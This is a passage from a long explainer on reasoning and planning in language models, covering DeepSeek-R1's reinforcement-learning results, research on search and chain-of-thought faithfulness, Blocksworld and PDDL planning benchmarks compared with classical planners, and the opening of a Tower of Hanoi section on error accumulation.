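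Two kinds of leakage could have inflated these results. The model might have already seen the test problems, but R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release. The base model might also have picked up its style of reasoning from o1 or similar models, since its training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before o1. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gain is much smaller, but it shows that the method doesn't depend on copying an earlier reasoning model.

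R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME.

Judging by the scores after each training stage, the skill seems to carry over only partly to tasks without checkable answers. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares general-purpose answers, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The AlpacaEval score rose most in the final stage, from 62.1% to 87.6%, when the team added rewards from models trained to predict what users prefer.

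These results bear on LeCun's claim. R1 needed a check on its answers to learn to solve competition problems, but it solves new ones without that check. However, the new problems closely resemble the ones it trained on, and its much smaller gain in general writing is what LeCun would expect.

### Whether this is search

R1's chains of thought often look like search. The model proposes an approach, tests it, rejects it and tries another. It also writes more on harder problems. On problems from 2024 competitions, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and solved 61.8% overall. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Voting among 16 of GPT-4o's answers barely helped, though it used more tokens in total than R1. When a model makes independent attempts, it can't use the failure of one to improve another, whereas within a single chain it can use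 everything it has already written. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the two models differ in many other ways.

In a more controlled test, described in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similar, low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results often and sometimes backtracked, while Llama seldom did either.

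The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write attempts at Countdown that included these habits, and trained Llama on those attempts before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, so it had learned from the approach in the examples rather than their answers. When the examples were the same length but contained only placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so extra room for computation was not enough.

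In the version that taught all the habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This is good evidence that the training selects for search, at least in a game where search helps. But the method relies on GPT-4o-mini to recognise each habit from the text, and the model may do some evaluation without writing it down. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments such as "too high" and tried one candidate after another until it found a solution.

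How thorough is the search? Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander. They imagine a tree in which every step offers two branches, with solutions at m of the endpoints, d levels down. A systematic search always finds one. If a model instead keeps each branch it needs with probability q and otherwise overlooks it, its chance of success is

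$$p = 1-(1-q^{\,d-1})^m.$$

If q is 0.9 and a problem has ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 5, but its success rate falls to 77% at a depth of 20 and 6% at a depth of 50. With a single solution, the rates are 66%, 14% and 0.6%. A model can therefore look thorough on short problems with many solutions and then fail quite suddenly on longer ones. For one solution, the formula has the same form as LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ, with overlooked branches in place of errors. The same objection applies, because the formula assumes that the model never returns to a branch it skipped. It also treats the routes to different solutions as independent, although routes in a tree share their early branches.

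The paper's transcripts are more persuasive than the formula. Lu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13. One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). The other alternated between two failed ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. An ordinary search program avoids this repetition by keeping a list of the states it has visited, whereas a model has to find them again in its own text.

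Lu and colleagues count a search as systematic only if every step is valid, it reaches a solution and it contains no unnecessary steps, a standard few human mathematicians would meet. They tested models from early 2025 and made them write in a fixed format so that a program could check the steps, which may have hurt performance. But R1's own scores are consistent with their findings. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for a single attempt, so one chain often misses a solution that another finds. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a game about combining elements to make new ones. R1 repeated itself less than ordinary language models and scored close to humans, but it tried more new combinations that failed than people or o1 did.

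An outside program could keep better track of the search, and DeepSeek tried one called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo used this method to play Go, exploring a tree of moves with the help of a value network, which estimates how promising each position is. Guo and colleagues say the method could improve their model's answers once they had a trained value network, but they couldn't get the model to keep improving through its own searches. Text has far more possible continuations than a game of Go, and limiting how many the search explored at each point left it stuck in poor regions. It was also hard to train a value network to rate unfinished reasoning.

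*DeepSeek-R1* did not rule out tree search, and others have since returned to it. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into training by cutting answers into pieces of 256 tokens, so an answer of 16,384 tokens has about 64 pieces. Longer pieces leave fewer places for the search to branch.

It seems fair to call R1's reasoning search, since it tries alternatives and drops those that fail. But nothing guarantees that it will cover every possibility or detect when it is repeating itself.

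### New ability or better odds

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail, so the training can only build on successes the model already has occasionally. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller general-purpose models went badly, possibly for a related reason. The models' responses got longer but were mostly repetitive. Researchers disagree about whether the training can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

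In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the coverage of trained models and their base models over different numbers of attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

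Training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and B on none. Its average single-attempt accuracy has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

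Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good solutions easier to find but adds no new kind of reasoning. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one, did raise coverage at every number of attempts. DeepSeek also found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output reached 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while one of the same size reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates.

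One objection to the measurement is that a base model making hundreds of attempts at a problem with a numerical answer will sometimes get it right by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the chain of thought is also correct, and reports that trained models then do better at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem and read some of the chains themselves. They found at least one sound derivation for five of six very hard AIME problems the base model had solved. The sample is small, but lucky guesses can't explain the results in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by accident.

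A second reply is that longer training, or training in other fields, might give a different result. The public programming model that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 updates, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and they left open whether much longer training would change their finding. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve. But it also describes an opposing view, that this happens only in fields where the base model was already well trained and that training could add much more in other fields. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which training occasionally produced correct solutions that the base model had never reached.

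*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to a missing training signal. The model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are the problems that most need a new approach. The paper proposes a curriculum, which usually means training on easier problems before harder ones.

Some of the disagreement is about what "new" means. Yue and colleagues observe that even random tokens would eventually spell out any solution. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 80%, the model completes the proof about 11% of the time. No single step is new, but the proof was out of reach before and is now easy to get. Yue and colleagues' experiments are good evidence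 that short training runs on a fixed set of problems mostly improve the odds. They are weaker evidence about long training on problems of increasing difficulty, where small improvements can compound.

### What the written steps do

Much of the evidence for search comes from reading the chains, which assumes that a model is searching when its text looks like a search. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues object to this assumption in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They argue that describing the text as thinking gives a false idea of how models work and leads to questionable research.

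Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that give reason to doubt that a model's answer always depends on the content of its chain of thought. A 2024 study at New York University found that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025 Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right solution after writing an invalid trace. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60% of the steps written by leading open-weight models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

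A row of dots gives a model more room to compute in parallel, but it can't carry a result from one pass to the next, so it shouldn't help with a task such as tracking the cups, where each step depends on the one before. Placeholder tokens didn't help Llama with Countdown. The study of low-effect steps implies that chains contain a lot of padding, but the large losses after He and colleagues erased whole chains suggest that the other steps can still be essential.

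The experiment with wrong traces is harder to dismiss. It shows at least that a model can benefit from writing intermediate text whose apparent meaning is irrelevant to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, concludes that such text can have an interpretable meaning but doesn't have to, and recommends having something other than the model verify the solution.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", in which the intermediate text makes a good answer more likely to come next, much as mumbling related words can help a person remember a name. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that a model that had solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would". He also dismissed the findings of Apple's critical puzzle study as the result of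 a quirk in models that are now obsolete.

Bubeck invited readers to look at the chain of thought themselves, but OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw text private, outside researchers must work mostly with smaller open models, and their findings may not apply to the best models. Open models' chains can also be misleading. For R1, human annotators rewrote sample chains in a conversational style before training, and Guo and colleagues warn that the resulting vivid, first-person style mainly reflects their own design choices. A "wait" in R1's output is therefore weak evidence of a change in reasoning unless what follows differs from what came before.

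Retrieval could explain a lot, but it doesn't fit the cup experiment well, since the model could only guess once its written arrangements were gone. To carry out a search, a chain has to store states and influence what the model tries next. It doesn't have to be an honest or complete report of everything the model computes. The best evidence on this comes from changing the text and seeing what happens to the answer, and so far the result depends on the task and the model.

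### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

If the words matter less than the computation they allow, a model might be able to reason without them. A model normally ends each forward pass by reducing its hidden vector, a long list of numbers, to a single token and discarding the rest. Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, skips this step during reasoning and feeds the vector back in as the next input. The model still gets another pass through all its layers, so it can compute in sequence as it does with written text. It goes back to producing words when it has finished reasoning.

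A vector can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, somewhat like a search that follows several branches together, whereas a token commits the model to one. Later methods feed back a blend of several likely tokens, or run the same layers repeatedly before each token. These approaches are closer to the search over abstract representations that LeCun favours, although the vectors still come from a model trained on text, and there is no separate world model. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that whether an intermediate vector corresponds to a word is "beside the point".

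Search is harder when a model reasons in vectors instead of words. GRPO compares different answers to the same question, which ordinary models produce by picking tokens at random. A vector fed back unchanged gives the same result every time, so the randomness has to come from somewhere else. Neither a program nor a person can easily check a vector in the middle of a chain, as they could a written equation.

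## Blocksworld and the planning competitions: from failure to rivalling classical planners

Automated planning is the branch of AI that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Its test problems state all the rules, so a program can check every step of a proposed plan. This makes them a direct test of LeCun's view that language models can't predict the consequences of actions. In 2023 the best language models failed most of these problems. By 2026 a language model could solve slightly more competition problems than the leading classical planners, which are non-learned programs that search for a valid plan for a formally described problem.

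### A planning problem with three blocks

In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is next to them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
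       (clear c) (clear b) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A block is clear if nothing stands on it, and any statement missing from the starting state is false. A second file, the domain, contains the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can carry it out, and effects, which become true or false afterwards:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
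  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The other three actions are putting a block down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. The shortest plan for the example has six steps:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
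5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

VAL, the standard plan validator, starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final state with the goal. It would reject any plan that began by picking up A, because A isn't clear while C is on it.

The two parts of the goal interfere with each other. If the hand puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can lift B. If it puts B on C while C is still on A, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but five have 501 and ten have nearly 59 million. A planner can avoid searching through them by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, although a shorter plan often exists.

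Classical planners search without being given the shortcut, using a heuristic that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Many heuristics come from solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. In the example, the hand would still count as empty after it lifted C, so step 2 would be unnecessary and the estimate would be five actions instead of six.

### Why researchers concluded that models could not plan

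*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Arizona State University, uses types of problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Planning software generates the questions and checks the answers, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks reasonable.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, averaged across domains, could run without errors and reach the goal. GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 36% when the prompt told it to write out the state before each action. People given Blocksworld problems did much better. GPT-4 solved 14% of problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane.

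The researchers then disguised the problems as Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules the same but replaces the names of actions and predicates with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. This doesn't affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meanings of the names. GPT-4's success rate fell from 34% to 4%, and to 2% when the names were random strings.

In a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati concluded that language models retrieve plans resembling ones they have seen rather than working plans out. He also explained why other researchers had reported success. Planning requires knowing what actions are available and assembling them so that they don't interfere with one another. Language models are good at the first part, and the second hardly matters for something like a wedding plan that nobody will execute literally.

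GPT-4's success rate fell almost to zero on disguised problems, even though the prompt contained all the rules. It reached only 10% when the prompt also explained how to translate the disguised words back. These results are strong evidence that GPT-4 could not follow the rules reliably. A drop in performance doesn't by itself show that a model is only retrieving, because people also reason better about familiar things.

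Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the problems disguised with unrelated words and 37.3% of those disguised with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of at least 20 steps.

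o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per 100 problems, compared with less than $2 for any of the ordinary language models tested. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### Putting a checker in the loop

While models were failing on their own, the Arizona State group proposed a way to use them anyway. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, a view close to LeCun's. (The paper thanks him for discussions.) But models are good at suggesting candidates, so the group's proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs them with outside critics in a loop:

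1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Critics examine the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct, and soft critics judge matters such as style, for which a language model may be good enough.
3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

Suppose the model's first plan for the three blocks begins by picking up A. VAL reports that A isn't clear, and the next prompt includes this error. The model might then propose unstacking C first.

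Any plan the loop returns is valid, because VAL has checked it and accepts only valid plans. This would be true even if the plans were generated at random. But VAL checks plans only against the PDDL files, so if block B is glued to the table and the files don't mention it, VAL will approve a plan that lifts B. The loop may also fail to find a plan, because the model might never propose a valid one.

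With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4's success rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on package delivery. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%. VAL was just as reliable there, but GPT-4 rarely produced anything close to a working plan. Even with an exact check, this kind of search therefore fails if the generator isn't good enough.

A better model can replace the generator. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1 did better inside the loop than alone, and that its accepted plans had the same guarantee.

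### The 2023 competition problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the most thorough test of newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The tasks were much larger than those in PlanBench. Some Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks and required plans of over 1,000 steps.

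Each model got the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and could not use tools, so it could not run a planner or check its plan with VAL. VAL checked the plans afterwards. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition track in which any valid plan counts.

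The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
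| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a warehouse) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total (360 tasks)** | **204** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 is probably due to its training for reasoning.

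Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 tasks than Scorpion Maidu, with a single attempt at each, so the two are roughly level. The totals also depend on the choice of domains, since Gemini did better in four and Scorpion Maidu in the other four. The three classical planners tested, including DecStar, another competition winner, would solve 253 tasks if the best one were used for each domain.

The models did especially well in domains such as Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same pattern many times. Gemini's chains of thought show that in Blocksworld it often used the shortcut of putting every block on the table first. It was recalling a known method, but it still had to work out which blocks were clear at each of several hundred steps. Sokoban has no comparable shortcut, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5 and Gemini each solved only a third of the Sokoban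 tasks. This suggests that their advantage comes more from recognising and carrying out a good strategy than from exploring alternatives.

Even so, the results are strong evidence against the prediction that language models can't work out the consequences of actions. GPT-5 wrote one valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps. If errors were independent and never repaired, a model would need an error rate below about one in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. The models had no checker while solving the tasks, although their training may have included similar problems with automatic checks.

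Corrêa and colleagues repeated the whole test with random strings in place of all the names. Models that solved more of the ordinary tasks generally lost a smaller share of them, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost little:

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
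| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it regularly recognised the disguised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. But it never recognised the other four domains, and it lost seven tasks in each group of four, so recognition doesn't explain why it did so well. It used more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

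The largest caveat is that the language models need far more computing resources. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Anyone who already has a PDDL description of a problem will usually do better with a classical planner, which also never returns an invalid plan.

### Weaknesses reported in 2026

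Several studies from 2026 give a less favourable picture, often because they tested weaker models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 small Blocksworld problems and gradually replaced the names with meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% when all the names were meaningless. The problems were otherwise identical, so the names must have caused the drop, although 40 problems are too few to measure its size precisely. But the model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model without reasoning training, and every problem could be solved in ten steps or fewer. Renaming reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance far less, even on much harder tasks.

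A planner can show that a goal is achievable by finding one plan, but to show that a goal is impossible it must rule out every plan. It can do this by checking all the possibilities or by finding a general reason, such as that block A can't be both above and below block B. In 2024, o1-preview recognised only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible, and wrote complete but invalid plans for 54.

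*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports an even lower rate. Its systems recognised impossible tasks in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and they called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. The researchers deliberately chose models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test impossible tasks.

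The same study compared writing a complete plan with acting one step at a time, where an illegal action ended the attempt. The best success rate on solvable tasks was 77.5% for complete plans and 40% for acting. The agents could check the current state before each action but did so only 7.3% of the time. Tree of Thoughts, which had worked well on the Game of 24, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. One likely reason is that a model's ratings of partial plans guide the search poorly when the model can't tell which actions are legal.

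*SokoBench*, by Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. They tested DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini (the description of the set-up names GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini). Accuracy fell steeply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

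This seems hard to reconcile with valid plans of several hundred steps. Part of the difference may come from the models, since GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, but the format probably matters more. PDDL gives every location its own name, whereas these corridors were drawn with rows of identical characters, which the models had to count. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscounting. A corridor offers no choices, so the test measures how well a model reads a picture made of text and keeps track of its position, and hardly measures search.

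Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly. The model usually wrote PDDL that the planner could run, but often for a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved the wrong problem. This result fits LeCun's objection to text as a medium better than his objection that models can't predict consequences. But a planning loop had helped a great deal in full Sokoban puzzles. Monti and colleagues cite earlier tests in which o1-preview solved 10 to 12% of them alone and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system.

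**Shortest plans.** In the competition test, any valid plan counted. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan in Blocksworld. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops the model. In their main test, every block needed for the goal tower started in a different tower, and the lowest one was already on the table. The length of the shortest plan is then

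$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|T|-1),$$

where T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does adding each goal block after the first to the new tower. If three goal blocks lie under four, two and three others, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found plans of exactly this length for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. Beyond about 25 goal blocks, LAMA failed or returned plans with more and more unnecessary steps. A*, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within 60 seconds.

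The comparison favours the model because the layout makes it optimal to uncover each block in turn and stack it. A solver that recognises this hardly needs to search. In a harder version, each tower held two goal blocks, which could be in the wrong order. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, compared with 21% in the main test. Its plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of plans that follow the optimum almost perfectly. Since Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well as Scorpion Maidu in the competition test, this weakness can't be explained by the model being old or small. Corrêa and colleagues also say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

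In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models keep the lists that an ordinary search program keeps: states still to explore, states visited, dead ends and candidate answers. Each model could read and write these lists as files. Seven of the eight models that could work this way did no better with the files than with an ordinary chain of thought.

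The models were open-weight ones with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger models might make better use of the files. They also weren't writing whole plans. They answered 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as which actions are possible now or whether a situation can ever arise. Huang and colleagues found that two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is

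$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on them, and σ converts each difference into a probability. The first ability is working out what an action does immediately. The second is judging what is reachable in the long run. If a model has a 90% chance on the first part of a question and a 20% chance on the second, it answers correctly 18% of the time, and no improvement in the first ability can raise that above 20%.

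Larger models and longer chains of thought improved the first ability but barely affected the second. The difference resembles the one in the Game of 24 between an immediately visible arithmetic error and a legal move that leads to a dead end. It may also explain why keeping lists didn't help, since a list of visited states doesn't indicate which unvisited states are worth exploring.

### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

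The experiments with GPT-4 suggested that language models are poor at verifying their own plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked when a transformer could learn to do this well. Since a model can train only on plans of limited length, they examined whether what it learns carries over to longer plans and to problems with more objects.

The answer depends largely on whether counting actions is enough to work out the state. In Blocksworld, every effect of an action changes the state, because the hand can lift a block only when it is empty and release one only when it is full. One can therefore tell whether the hand is empty without following the plan in order, by starting at 1, adding 1 for each release and subtracting 1 for each lift. After three lifts and two releases, the result is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so the hand is full.

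Attention lets a transformer make such counts over text of any length. Sarrof and colleagues call a domain well-formed if every effect always changes the state, and prove that transformers can learn to check plans of any length in such domains. The same is true of domains where actions never make anything false.

In other domains, counting can give the wrong answer. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag, even if the bag already holds one, and another removes all the red balls. After two additions and then one removal, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The checker has to find the last action that added or removed red balls, and the theory predicts that transformers won't learn to do this reliably for plans longer than those in training. It predicts the same for some domains in which an action's effects depend on the current state. For example, if pressing a button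 switches a light between on and off, the checker has to determine whether the number of presses is odd or even.

Experiments with small transformers supported this. The researchers trained the models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains, declined in the one with coloured balls, and was no better than chance in a puzzle about switching lights. When the researchers rewrote the light puzzle so that each action specified which lights were on beforehand, the problem became well-formed and the model learned to check the plans.

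About 70% of the domains in the competition track that Corrêa and colleagues used are well-formed, which may partly explain why models do well on them. But the theorem is about checking plans, which is easier than finding them, and it assumes idealised training. The models in the experiments also had to give a verdict immediately after reading the plan. A model that writes out the state after each action, as in the cup experiment, doesn't have to rely on counting.

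### Planners built from model-written code

Language models can also help classical planners. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's faulty plans to LPG, a planner that repairs flaws in a starting plan. LPG needed fewer search steps with these plans than with an empty or random one.

A newer method uses the language model only to set up the planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models to write a heuristic for each domain as a Python function. A function written for Blocksworld might count two actions for each of the three blocks that have to move in the earlier example and return six. That is the exact number of actions needed, while the general method of ignoring negative effects gives five. The planner then explores the states with the lowest estimates first. A bad heuristic can slow the search down, but it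 can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself still applies the rules of the domain.

On domains from the 2023 competition, the model-written heuristics solved more tasks than hFF, a standard heuristic that ignores the negative effects of actions. They did so even when hFF ran in Fast Downward, a C++ planner that is much faster than the Python planner used for the model-written heuristics. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea in Rust, including to problems that are hard to express in PDDL, and reports results that often match those of the best planners for numeric problems.

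Thought of Search examined the states in order. This works for the few thousand states of the Game of 24 but would not work for a tower of several hundred blocks, where the search needs guidance. A language model can write heuristics that guide the search without any further calls to the model while it runs. Someone still has to write an accurate formal description of the actions for each new domain.

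## Tower of Hanoi: whether small errors defeat long plans

GPT-5's valid elevator plan had 1,729 steps. LeCun argues that small errors must add up to failure in a text that long. His formula for the chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 1%, a model would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. In his 2024 slides, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

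The Tower of Hanoi became the best-known test of this argument because its solutions get very long while each step stays easy. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed on puzzles with more than about eight disks. In November another group's system made more than a million moves without an error, using a smaller model that wasn't trained for reasoning.

### What the formula assumes

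The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Without independence, the same average error rate can produce very different success rates. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong on average might misread the rules in one attempt out of 100 and get every step of that attempt wrong, in which case the other 99 attempts succeed at any length. Or it might always go wrong at one particular step in every hundred, in which case no attempt at 100 steps succeeds.

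The formula also leaves out repairs. If the model, or a program around it, repaired 99% of the errors, the effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps would then rise from 0.004% to 90%.

### The puzzle

A stack of n disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

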